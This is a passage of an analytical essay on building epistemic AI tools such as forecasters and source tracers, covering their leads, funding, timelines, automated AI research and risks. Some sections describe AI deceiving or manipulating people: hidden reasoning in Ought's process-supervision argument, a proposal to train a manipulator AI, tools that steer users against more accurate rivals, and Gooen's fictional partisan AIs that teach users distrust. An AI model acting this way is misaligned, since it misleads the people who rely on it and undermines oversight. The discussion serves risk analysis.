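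Elicit relied on other organisations from the beginning. According to UBC Wiki, it uses language models such as GPT and a database of papers called Semantic Scholar. A better model from OpenAI could therefore improve both Elicit and one of its main rivals. The larger companies haven't made Elicit redundant, because it still offers specialised features such as extracting data from papers and showing their citation counts.

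It is hard to tell what those companies copied from Elicit, because searching for sources, reading them and writing a summary with citations is a fairly obvious design that they might have arrived at on their own. Elicit's clearest influence is on the field, since Finnveden cited its developer, Ought, as a model for later projects.

In the worked estimate, a 24-month lead is worth four times as much as a six-month one, but only if the decision is made during the lead. Elicit's lead over the largest companies ended in early 2025. If the hardest decisions about AI come after that, the lead did little to help with them directly. Finnveden also thought that automating highly structured literature reviews, which such tools do well, would not speed up strategic work very much.

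### FutureSearch: rivals within two years

FutureSearch was already developing AI forecasters when Finnveden wrote his 2024 essay. It is a company, so it isn't clearly a safety-motivated project, but Open Philanthropy had paid it to develop tests of AI forecasting. FutureSearch lists several senior staff who previously worked at Metaculus, including its chief executive, Dan Schwarz. Skills from Metaculus therefore helped to start FutureSearch, but Metaculus lost the people who had them.

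Any lead it had over other start-ups lasted about two years at most. By July 2026 Preseen and Mantic had competing systems. In an undated podcast, The Futurists' *Machine Forecasting*, Schwarz said people working with AI could beat people working alone, but AI alone still fell short. In a later interview, The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he said AI had passed the best human forecasters within the previous six months. Several other developers' systems seemed to catch up with those forecasters around the same time. The most likely common cause is better base models, which all of them could use.

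An advantage can also fade quickly in trading. A founder of Preseen told Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Nobody has independently verified this. The founder didn't expect to repeat this return, because his system had already taken the easy money and people with similar AIs had started to compete for the rest.

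FutureSearch's work on testing may outlast its lead in forecasting. When Coefficient Giving invited proposals for new tests of forecasting accuracy, it asked applicants to show how they would improve on existing tests, and named FutureSearch's Bench to the Future as an example. FutureSearch also published a detailed criticism of early claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters, and Metaculus drew on that criticism to explain why it distrusted the claims.

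Commercial demand has led the company to put some of its effort into work that may be a sensible way to earn money but is not closely related to advising a government on AI. In March 2026, its website advertised an AI agent that fills in spreadsheets with information from the web, using software prices as the example, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki.

### The forecasting systems of 2024

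In 2024 several teams built forecasting systems around existing language models. Halawi and colleagues' system searched for relevant news, reasoned about the question several times and combined the resulting forecasts. A system by Phan and colleagues seemed to do slightly better than a human crowd on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. But it needed a statistical correction to its probabilities, which the researchers didn't apply to the crowd's. Halawi also found that the result didn't hold on a different set of questions.

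In Metaculus's first year of contests, from July 2024 to June 2025, such engineering achieved little on an older model. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the choice of base model mattered most. Bots that gave a leading model a single prompt finished in the top five. The contests didn't directly test the research teams' systems, but they suggest that a carefully built system could lose its advantage within months if its makers didn't replace its base model.

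By autumn 2025 almost all the surveyed builders were using leading models, and differences in engineering began to show. The five best bots beat a plain version of the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. Base models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the bots' lead was worth between

5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 6 months and 11 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 12 months

Metaculus summarises this as nine months. That is probably too high for a typical project, because the calculation uses the five most successful bots and some of their success was luck. However, Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that by July 2026 several people in the field thought nine months was too low.

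More work doesn't reliably produce a longer lead. In the same survey, the time people spent building a bot had almost no correlation with its score, although everyone who reported at least 80 hours won some prize money. Careful tuning could even make a bot worse. Metaculus optimised one prompt to match the crowd's forecasts. The optimised prompt did well in development, but in the live autumn contest it scored 2.76 points per question, while the original prompt scored 4.71.

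The methods outlasted the systems. In autumn 2025, 86 per cent of the winners combined several forecasts, and other teams adopted the statistical correction that Phan and colleagues had used. Some builders may have found these methods independently. Builders can apply the methods to each new model, so a team that keeps working might stay about half a year ahead, while one that publishes its code and disbands will soon fall behind.

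Metaculus's forecasting contests for bots have lasted even longer. They were already running when Finnveden wrote in August 2024 and were still attracting hundreds of entrants two years later. Developers can use the same test through several generations of models, which can help them if the test is good but mislead them throughout if it is flawed. Nobody knows how much more slowly AI forecasting would have improved without these contests, since traders would have paid for better forecasts anyway.

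These histories make a six-month lead a reasonable assumption for a competent project that keeps up with new models. They give much less support for any particular probability that officials will use its advice. Mantic's work for the British government shows that some officials will pay for such help, but one example can't show how often officials would act on it in a crisis.

### People and money in 2026

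There is no authoritative count of the people building epistemic AI for safety reasons. 80,000 Hours wrote in September 2025 that only "a handful of projects" were building tools for epistemics and coordination. If that means five to fifteen projects with five to fifteen full-time staff each, the total is between 25 and 225 people. This is a guess based on a vague phrase, and it leaves out staff at AI companies and most commercial forecasters. By comparison, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as governance.

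The figures for money are slightly better. Coefficient Giving's call for projects in AI forecasting and sound reasoning offered $8 million to $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million lasting six months to two years. The foundation stopped accepting applications on 7 February 2026. Later that month it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. It says that the fund has been inactive since 30 March but that it still makes important forecasting grants through other funds. It hasn't abandoned epistemic AI either, since a March notice, CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), includes it among the subjects for which people could seek funding for courses, fellowships and events.

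The Forecasting Fund made $15.9 million in grants in 2025, by an unofficial count, but that includes work on human forecasting. Philanthropic spending on epistemic AI in 2026 is therefore plausibly between $3 million and $20 million, though this too is a guess and excludes private investment. Four forecasting start-ups alone had together raised more than $15 million, so private funding may well exceed philanthropic funding in the most commercial part of the field.

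### Why a small field may still offer low returns

80,000 Hours takes the small number of projects as a sign that "low-hanging fruit" remains. The first people to enter a neglected field can often choose the best opportunities. But a field can also be small because good opportunities are hard to find, or because people tried and gave up.

According to undated workshop notes published by Manifold, a prediction-market company, participants thought they could raise money more easily than people in most new fields, but they had no projects ready to spend it on. They wanted more founders, and noted that hackathons (short events where people build prototypes) don't have a great record of producing new companies or finished products. EA Funds, which is launching a fund for work on transformative AI, expects a similar problem in the wider field, with a lot of philanthropic money arriving before there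 are enough organisations to use it.

If this is right, one unusually capable founder may make much more difference than another million dollars. In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* tried to help such people get started, with stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks of work on pilot projects. That is enough time to build a prototype, but probably not to persuade a government ministry to rely on it.

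A count of safety-motivated staff also leaves out everyone else doing the same work. A newcomer to forecasting may be one of a few dozen people with her motives, but she competes with start-ups, trading companies and the engineers who improve base models. Far fewer people, whatever their motives, develop tools for moral reasoning, partly because nobody knows how to test them well, and a newcomer would face that problem too.

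Some tools may also need a minimum amount of work before they are useful. A source-tracing system that covers one article in a hundred will rarely help a reader, so ten people might achieve almost nothing where a hundred could build something useful. In such cases, the first people to join accomplish the least unless others follow.

A funder therefore needs to know why nobody has built a particular tool. A small project could make a real difference if users want the tool but no company can profit from it. The lack of competitors is a warning sign if users don't want the tool, or if the next base model will do the same job.

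## When the tools would have to be ready

The value of bringing a tool forward by only a few months depends on what happens in those months. Suppose AI able to run a convincing mass-deception campaign will arrive in month 12, and a tool that helps officials expose such campaigns is due in month 14. Officials would have no good defence for two months. If a project speeds the tool up by three months, it arrives in month 11, before the threat. Forethought thinks even small speed-ups could matter a great deal because they could change the order in this way.

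A one-month speed-up would cut the unprotected period from two months to one. If the harm builds gradually, as with ordinary fraud, that might prevent about half the damage. It would help much less against an attacker who needs to succeed only once, for example by swinging the vote on an irreversible treaty, because they can strike on the first day.

Nobody knows the dates this precisely. If the danger is equally likely to arrive at any time between months 10 and 16, moving the tool from month 14 to month 11 raises the chance that the tool comes first from 33 to 83 per cent. If the danger is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 36 months, the same speed-up raises that chance only from 61 to 69 per cent. A small speed-up therefore helps most when the tool and the danger are likely to arrive close together. Such timing may be fairly common, since a model good enough to plan a deception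 campaign is probably good enough to help detect one.

### Why a month counts for more when AI moves fast

The most widely used measure of AI progress is the "time horizon", from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long skilled people are estimated to take. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January 2026 update of these estimates, cites METR's earlier finding that the horizon doubled every seven months and puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months.

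During a delay, the horizon grows by a factor of

2^(length of delay ÷ doubling time)

A three-month delay multiplies the length of the tasks AI systems can handle by 2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7 if that length doubles every four months, and by 2^(3/7) ≈ 1.35 if it doubles every seven. If a tool was due when AI systems could handle ten-hour tasks, officials would instead get it when systems could handle tasks of about 17 hours at the faster pace, or 13.5 hours at the slower one.

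These figures measure task length, and a system that can do tasks 1.7 times as long isn't necessarily 1.7 times as dangerous. The tasks are mainly in software engineering because success there is clear and an AI can check its own work, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The figures are weak evidence of how fast AI is improving at persuasion or policy advice. A model that succeeds half the time still needs supervision, and the tasks it completes four times in five are much shorter. The essay on the January update predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing spending.

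### What will be scarce when AI does the research

In April 2026, Forethought asked what happens to epistemic AI when AI systems do much of the work of building it. Two years earlier, the main obstacle had been the quality of the underlying models. By 2026 a larger obstacle was that few people had put serious effort into building the tools, and Forethought was fairly confident that some useful ones could already work well but didn't exist. As AI takes over more of the development, it expects three other things to become scarce:

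- **Computing power.** Developers will need it to run the AI researchers, carry out their experiments and perhaps train specialised models.
- **Trust.** An excellent tool achieves nothing if the people who need it use a worse one, or none.
- **Ground truth.** AI researchers can improve a tool quickly only if they have some way to tell a better version from a worse one.

OpenAI's own usage suggests how expensive the computing power could be. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at customer prices, while usage at the 90th percentile was $23,000 a day. Coefficient Giving usually offered grants of up to $1 million in its call for epistemic projects. A $1 million grant would pay for one researcher's agents for a little over a year at the median rate, but for only about six weeks at the higher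 one. OpenAI's own costs may be lower, and agents will probably get cheaper, but a small charity that planned to automate its research could still run short of money.

Forethought's analysis gives reasons both to wait and to start now. If ten engineers would need a year to build a tool today, but AI could build it in one month starting in month 18, then starting now would deliver the tool only seven months sooner, in month 12 rather than month 19. That head start would be worthwhile if an important decision came in month 15, but would matter little if the decision came in month 40. Finnveden calls the prospect of later help from AI one of the best arguments against working on such questions today, though he isn't sure the help will arrive before the problems do.

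The other piece of advice is to start now on anything that more AI labour won't speed up. In the deception example, the danger arrives after 12 months of progress in AI models. Suppose the tool needs eight months of the same progress, followed by six months in which officials test it and learn when to trust it. If AI progress doubles in speed, the danger arrives in month 6. The tool's technical part is ready in month 4, but the six months with officials take as long as before, so the tool arrives in month 10. The unprotected period grows from two months to four.

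If the team starts working with officials immediately, using a cruder version of the tool, that work finishes in month 6. The tool is then ready just as the danger arrives if progress is fast, and four months before it if progress is slow. This assumes that officials can apply what they learn from the crude version to a better one. That is plausible for habits such as asking for a probability before a decision, but less so for judging how reliable the tool is, because its reliability changes with each new model.

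The two pieces of advice are compatible because they apply to different parts of a project. A team can start collecting human judgements, publishing forecasts and persuading a ministry to try them now, and leave most of the programming until later. Finnveden adds another early task, recording when each piece of AI training data was written. Training forecasting models only on old data requires these dates, which developers may find hard to reconstruct later.

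Forethought also suggests designing training exercises in which AI improves by working against itself, if there is good reason to think the results will be accurate. AI might eventually design such exercises itself, but it could become capable of learning from them before it can design them. In that case, having exercises already designed by people would help the tools develop sooner.

### How much AI research AI already does

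AI companies publish some evidence on how close this situation is. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. For each day of human work, its research organisation was running 3.1 days' worth of work by AI agents. But more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

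In November, OpenAI reported that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take people two to four hours had risen from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it had risen from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at monitoring training runs 79 per cent of the time, but at writing code to run finished models only 25 per cent. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from researchers delegating different tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

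OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the important ideas. But staff who work on the first stage of training said they had developed some ideas for the new GPT-6.2 Astra model in conversation with the company's coding assistant. One said his idea began to work well only after the assistant suggested a change.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, September 2026). The percentage depends on what Anthropic counts as leading, so it is hard to compare with OpenAI's success rates. Neither company's figures show how much faster its models are improving because of AI's contribution.

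METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its best public evidence is an index combining many test scores, on which Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change, and thought AI assistance probably accounted for most of it by October 2026.

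This is the strongest evidence available, because outsiders with unusual access produced it, but it has serious gaps. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. OpenAI's progress also looks less dramatic. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of a similar index, compared with the 14 a year that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates for the best models since late 2024. That is only 17 per cent faster, though the two figures cover different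 models and periods.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are much weaker evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, something else must be holding research back, because the models were improving only about twice as fast. But they may have overestimated. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are poor judges of such effects.

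The most important limitation of METR's result for epistemic AI is that it covers only well-specified tasks, where developers can easily tell success from failure. Wei Dai expects AI to advance fastest on such tasks. If progress has doubled on them but not in policy advice or moral reasoning, the tools for the hardest decisions are falling further behind the technology those decisions are about. This is an inference, because METR didn't measure that gap, but it fits some OpenAI researchers' complaint that their agents lack "research taste".

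### Outsiders find out late

People outside the companies may not know when the critical phase begins. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that estimated AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR could not reveal this until November. A government that relied on the public version would have learned this almost three months late. At the faster doubling time, that is most of the time it takes for the length of tasks AI can do to double.

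In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and defended the redactions, which he said avoided handing other developers "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His reason is fair, but such redactions mean that a project that waits for clear public proof will probably start late.

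### How far forecasts differ

The forecasts with the shortest timelines extend recent trends. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 if its figures kept rising as they had, and that the research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of the year. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation points to fully self-improving AI in less than a year, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong or progress may hit an obstacle. METR saw no clear obstacle for the next 12 months, but its view changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its current view.

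OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but companies have reasons to announce ambitious targets. The essay on METR's January update gives a median estimate of three years to artificial general intelligence. An earlier METR study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, is more cautious. It says that if recent trends hold, AI may match human researchers on difficult, months-long projects in under a decade. It also cites economic models in which automated research would then compress many years of progress into months.

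Some recent forecasts were too slow. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15 to 30 per cent in 2026. But one wrong forecast is a poor reason to adopt the shortest forecast, particularly when the estimate that contradicted it is so uncertain. Even fully automated AI research would not by itself determine when decisions about treaties or the rights of AI systems are made, because experiments, factories and governments could all slow its effects on the rest of the world. A delay of decades remains possible, although anyone who expects one now has to explain why recent trends will stop or matter less than they seem to.

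### If the critical phase has begun

AI companies are already deciding whether to pause training, and Anthropic's chief executive has called for the whole industry to slow down, so a tool that takes a year to build may come too late for the decisions it was meant to inform. The most useful work is getting existing tools to people who are about to make decisions.

A small team could, for example, offer an AI company's board forecasts about its next model. The team would use several forecasting systems to estimate the likelihood of a serious security incident if the company releases the model now, and if it waits three months for further tests. Setting this up might take weeks. Because nobody has publicly established how good such conditional forecasts are, the board should treat them as a second opinion and ask for the reasoning behind any large difference. Finnveden also proposes a product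 that quickly explains new events to officials, which might help them keep up with events for longer.

Source-tracing tools are worth deploying now inside institutions that have a specific document to check, but a system that is useful only once it covers most of the internet probably isn't worth starting. AI advisers on moral questions are also a poor choice, because there is no ground truth to check their answers against and nobody is likely to solve that problem in a few months. A simpler aid could list the hard-to-reverse commitments in a proposed policy so that leaders can postpone them.

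Rival groups also have little time left to agree on which AI methods to trust before they know the methods' results. Even an informal agreement between two governments to consult the same published forecasts would be worth seeking now, while some of the results are still unknown.

### If it comes in two to four years

This timeline suits the strategy best, because there is time to prepare and an early start still matters. But most software written today will be obsolete by then. In three years, AI's time horizon would grow about 35-fold if it doubled every seven months, and about 500-fold if it doubled every four. A team should therefore put most of its effort into work that will still be useful when the models change, such as tests, dated data and relationships with users.

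A forecasting service that scored 200 questions a year would have 600 results after three years. That is six times as many as the professionals answered in Metaculus's spring tournament, and would make the uncertainty in its average score about 60 per cent smaller. But much of that record would come from older models, so users would have to trust how the service chooses and tests models. Before switching to a new model, the service should publish how that model performs on the old questions, after making sure the model had no access to the answers.

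Conditional forecasts about AI policy deserve particular attention on this timeline, because three years is long enough to learn how well they work for decisions that governments make often, such as changes to export rules. That is also enough time for a ministry to use an AI adviser on routine questions, record when it was wrong, and train staff to challenge it. For moral and philosophical tools, it makes sense to research how to judge their answers, which may later lead to a working product.

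### If it is decades away

A six-month lead in 2027 will matter very little by 2050. Companies will have had time to build almost anything customers want, and people working on the rest will have far better AI to help them. The case for waiting is strongest on this timescale, and a charity that builds a forecasting product now should justify it by its benefits over the next few years.

Slow research makes more sense if there is more time to do it. Philosophers and computer scientists could study how people recognise good reasoning when nobody can check the answer. Dai thinks they should understand this before relying on AI for philosophy. Researchers could also record AI forecasts about the 2030s and 2040s and wait for the results, which would finally provide evidence on whether long-range forecasting works. Studies that follow people who use AI advisers for years could show whether they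 lose the ability to judge for themselves.

A funder who is unsure which timeline is right has some reason to favour the shorter ones. If the critical phase is decades away, most of what she doesn't fund this year can wait until next year, but if it is close, she may not get another chance. This doesn't justify funding every rushed project, since many would fail even if she is right about the date. Publishing and scoring conditional forecasts about AI policy is a good choice because it is useful on all three timelines. The forecasts could inform a decision this year, give their makers a track record by 2029, and provide data for research long after that.

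## Whether building them speeds up or arms something dangerous

Building an epistemic tool early is worthwhile only if the tool does more good than harm. Critics fear that work on epistemic AI could speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, help people with bad aims, or leave the public relying on tools that mislead them. A tool that is safe in one of these respects can still be risky in another.

### Routes from a tool to faster AI

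Forethought notes that a successful tool can bring more excitement and investment to AI, or draw talented people away from more central research. A method invented for one purpose may also help with others.

80,000 Hours thinks any extra hype would be insignificant next to the billions of dollars already going into AI. That is convincing as far as funding goes, since philanthropists probably spend no more than about $20 million a year on epistemic AI. But a useful idea can spread without much money. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of telling a model to think step by step. This simple technique helped with many kinds of problem, and the essay credits it with leading to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

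The essay criticises attempts to make AI better at the skills that alignment research needs, such as philosophical and conceptual reasoning. It argues that the same weaknesses, poor reasoning about messy ideas and unreliability where there is no ground truth, also hold back ordinary AI research. Fixing them would therefore speed up that research too, leaving less time for work that AI can't accelerate, such as campaigning for a pause. The essay leaves open whether such projects do harm on balance. Its argument would be weaker if researchers had improved a narrow skill with a method that didn't help with anything else.

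Forecasting research gives some evidence that methods do transfer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) trained language models on questions generated automatically from daily news. The resulting small specialised model matched much larger commercial ones, and its improvement in calibration carried over to other popular benchmarks. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained AI agents for eight days on yes-or-no questions about real events and rewarded them according to what happened. The agents improved in most subject areas, and the researchers concluded that the training had improved their general ability to gather information and reason.

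These gains are in forecasting and calibration, which are different skills from AI research. Still, an agent that can tell when it is probably wrong should waste less time on failed experiments, so the gains could plausibly speed up AI research somewhat.

Finnveden advised choosing projects that last, and Chandak and colleagues built the kind of question-writing software he recommended. But the largest AI companies can also adopt a method that keeps working as models grow, so the projects least likely to become obsolete may be the ones most likely to speed up AI.

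### How much acceleration a tool can justify

Forethought accepts that some useful tools will speed AI up a little. It would compare the benefit of having the tool earlier with what people lose by having less time to prepare for advanced AI. In a made-up example, suppose a tool lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and each extra month of preparation lowers it by 0.5 points. The most acceleration the tool could justify is

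(0.1 ÷ 0.5) × 30 days = 6 days

The benefits of a source-tracing project that brought transformative AI forward by an hour would easily outweigh the harm from acceleration. A new training method that brought it forward by a month would do five times as much harm as good. Someone who thinks an extra month of preparation is worth very little would accept much more acceleration, so people who value delay differently will judge the same project differently. Forethought also expects the balance to change over time, because giving up useful applications does more harm as AI affects more of what matters.

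Source tracing and fact-checking carry the least risk of acceleration because they apply existing models to documents, and much of the work is collecting sources and presenting results clearly. 80,000 Hours also thinks fact-checkers are much safer to build than tools that rely on strategic planning or persuasion.

Forecasting is in the middle because planning depends on it. An AI agent choosing between ten plans has to predict what each would lead to, so a better forecaster will help it choose. 80,000 Hours worries that AI systems that excel at planning could disempower people. The risk depends on what the project builds. A website that publishes forecasts from existing models adds little to what AI can do, but a new way to train forecasters might add a lot. Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, says in *My current claims and cruxes on LLM forecasting* that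 no clear line separates forecasting technology from general improvements in how language models reason.

General research agents carry the most risk, because an agent that can design experiments and interpret results in any field can do so in AI. Tools for conceptual reasoning are nearly as risky if the LessWrong essay is right about shared weaknesses.

The essay also points out an inconsistency in how some supporters defend work on reasoning. They say outsiders could easily improve conceptual reasoning because AI companies have neglected it, but also that outsiders can't speed up AI because companies have already found all the easy improvements. It is hard to believe both claims if conceptual reasoning overlaps with the skills that speed up AI. This is a fair criticism of projects that invent new reasoning methods, but it is much weaker against source tracing, which companies may neglect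 only because few people will pay for it.

The acceleration objection is therefore a good reason to avoid developing general research agents and new general-purpose training methods, but little reason to avoid developing tools that use existing models.

### The argument over Ought

People had this argument about Elicit while Ought was building it. Ought's stated mission was to "automate and scale open-ended reasoning". It wanted AI to become more helpful for research, long-term forecasting and decision-making than for persuasion or military robots.

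Ought's main safety argument concerned how it built the system. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* distinguished systems trained only on final results from systems built out of steps that people can understand and check. For example, the question "Was this a double-blind study?" could be split into smaller ones, such as whether there was a placebo and whether a particular paragraph mentions it. A model can answer the smallest question by pointing to the relevant words. Ought thought this method would help most with questions where nobody can check the outcome, such as policy decisions, and would leave less hidden reasoning in which a model could deceive people.

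In Ought's *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, one participant asked why the project wouldn't "kill us all", since people fear an AI that can plan its way through vague, complicated problems. Ought replied that the danger lay in having such abilities without knowing how to direct them towards good ends, and that its work was meant to prevent this. The questioner wasn't fully reassured. A system for high-quality reasoning could help with almost anything, unlike a chess program, which is hard to repurpose.

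Responding to similar concerns about its plans, Ought conceded that Elicit might make a "non-zero contribution" to AI capabilities. But it expected Elicit to reduce risk overall, because the tool would also lead to more and better thinking about safety and might encourage others to build AI more safely. Ought argued that if Elicit was useful enough to speed up AI research significantly, it would be just as useful for safety research.

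Helping safety research as much as AI research isn't enough, however. Suppose a tool makes all research 10 per cent faster and the pace of research alone decides when dangerous AI arrives. Safety researchers do 1.1 times as much each month but have only 1/1.1 as many months, so they finish the same amount of work as before. Anyone negotiating a treaty, which the tool can't speed up, loses about 9 per cent of the available time. To reduce risk overall, Ought needed Elicit to help safety more than it helped AI research. It planned to focus on safety researchers, but admitted that it wasn't yet doing so very well.

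Neither side measured Elicit's effect on AI progress. The direct effect was probably small at that stage, because Elicit mainly helped about 10,000 people a month review scientific papers. The critics had a stronger case against Ought's long-term plan for a general-purpose reasoning assistant, which would have been much more like a general research agent.

### Better foresight for people with bad aims

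Forecasts and analysis help people achieve their goals, including harmful ones. 80,000 Hours argues that truly malicious people are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from error, so better tools should prevent more harm than they enable.

Even if malice is rare, it can account for much of the harm. Suppose 100 organisations get an excellent AI adviser. Ninety-nine each use it to avoid a mistake that would have done one unit of harm. One uses it to seize control of a country and does 200 units. The adviser has then caused about twice as much harm as it prevented.

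The reply also leaves out people who are neither malicious nor mistaken. Gooen imagines a religious family that can predict with great certainty how to keep its children religious. The parents may sincerely want what is best for their children, but the children lose much of their freedom to decide. He also worries about companies that can forecast their customers' behaviour better than the customers can. Such a company can work out when someone is desperate enough to accept a bad deal. Better information makes this kind of harm more likely, because the company understands the consequences and gains from them.

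The 80,000 Hours reply is weakest when a few people have much better tools than everyone else. A defence minister who wanted to seize power could use an AI adviser to predict which officials would resist. Parliament, the courts and the opposition would be best placed to stop him, and with equally good advisers they might notice the preparations and respond. They would be less prepared to do so if only the minister had an adviser.

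An early advantage can also grow. Forethought worries that whoever has the best epistemic tools could use the better information to gain money or political influence, and then use those to stay ahead. Gooen sees no reason to expect better tools to dramatically change the balance of power in ways people can yet predict. That is only mildly reassuring, because a large, unpredictable change would still be dangerous.

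80,000 Hours recommends making the tools widely available and helping key institutions use them. This should work well for published forecasts, since everyone gets the same information at the same time. It works less well for tools that need a lot of computing power, because even if the software is free, a rich government can run ten thousand simulations where an opposition party can afford ten. Placing some projects inside AI companies, as Finnveden suggests, would add to those companies' advantage unless governments and other institutions soon got equally good tools.

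Wide access also conflicts with control over misuse. Ought planned to monitor how people used Elicit, restrict harmful uses and give priority to more altruistic users. An organisation can do this with a service it runs, but then it decides who gets good advice, a kind of power that Buterin would distrust. Chandak and colleagues released their models, code and data to everyone, which spreads the benefit widely, but they can't withdraw the models from someone who misuses them.

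### Studying persuasion without building a persuader

Research on how to lead people to the truth can also be misused. Researchers record how much each argument changed people's minds and whether its claim was true. A developer could use these records to train an AI to persuade people of true claims, but someone else could ignore the truth labels and train one to persuade people of anything.

Costello and colleagues' results make this a realistic worry. Their instruction to argue truthfully helped, but anyone who controls the model can delete it.

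Some proposals go further and involve building a manipulator on purpose. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden cites Tom Davidson's idea of training AI to manipulate people, studying the techniques it discovers and learning to detect them. This might give defenders the examples they lack. But the project would also produce a skilled manipulator and a list of its best methods. If either leaked, an attacker could use it immediately, while the public might take years to learn to recognise the methods.

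Research on epistemic AI is easier to defend when it measures whether people become better at judging new claims on their own. A finding that people judge better when they see the original records is hard to use against them. Researchers should be much slower to publish a finding that a certain tone of voice makes any claim more convincing, because it is easy to misuse.

### Tools that win trust they don't deserve

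Epistemic tools can also do harm when nobody is misusing them. Epistemic misalignment becomes much worse if people can't easily abandon a flawed tool.

Trust lock-in could begin with a mediocre tool. Suppose a ministry adopts an early source-tracing system, trains its staff to use it and stores five years of assessments in it. A more accurate system appears, and an official asks the old one whether to switch. Forethought worries that commercial incentives could lead companies to build tools that promote themselves and criticise their rivals. If the old system were built that way, it might advise the official against switching even though the new one is more accurate.

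Someone could also offer the public a "neutral" fact-checker designed to favour a party or a company. The conspiracy experiments suggest that users would struggle to notice. In the first experiment, participants rated the AI as about equally unbiased whether it had misled them or debunked their theory. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the misleading conversation and by 0.37 after the debunking one. These ratings came after a single conversation about theories that participants already found somewhat plausible, so they don't show how people would judge a tool they had used for years.

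Some people will want a biased tool. Ought distinguished people who seek one-sided evidence from those who end up with it by accident. To help people avoid doing so by accident, Elicit showed papers with different conclusions and avoided ranking papers by citation count. Ought expected that people seeking one-sided evidence would find Elicit no more useful in the long run than other AI search tools. It hoped that better tools would also make misleading arguments easier to expose.

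Gooen's *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in* describes what might happen if that hope fails. In his fictional 2028, each political camp has its own AI, which defends the camp's beliefs. A more accurate AI exists, but it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and one of the partisan AIs has become very good at teaching users to distrust it. At first the accurate AI wins bets against the others. The partisan AIs then accept the facts about the near future, where they would lose bets, and move their users' false beliefs to subjects nobody can test. Finally, they compete for people who haven't chosen a side.

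Although the story is fiction and is not evidence of how likely this is, it shows a real limit of forecasting contests. A good record of forecasting next month's events may not persuade someone whose AI has explained why those events don't matter. Costello and colleagues found that corrections worked well on people who had just been misled, but those people took part in the corrective conversation. Someone whose AI had spent years warning her about the source of a correction might never listen to that source.

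### When "someone will win anyway" fails

Forethought responds to the fear of lock-in by arguing that some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway. This argument is persuasive for forecasting and source tracing, because companies and governments already want those tools.

The reply fails when the project creates demand that would otherwise have come much later. Few people now rely on AI for moral advice. If a respected charity persuaded ministries to start, the ministries would choose a tool before anyone knew how to test one. If they waited three years, they might have better tests to guide the choice. Forethought seems to recognise this danger, since it worries that people may adopt tools for conceptual research too easily, before anyone has a good way to evaluate them.

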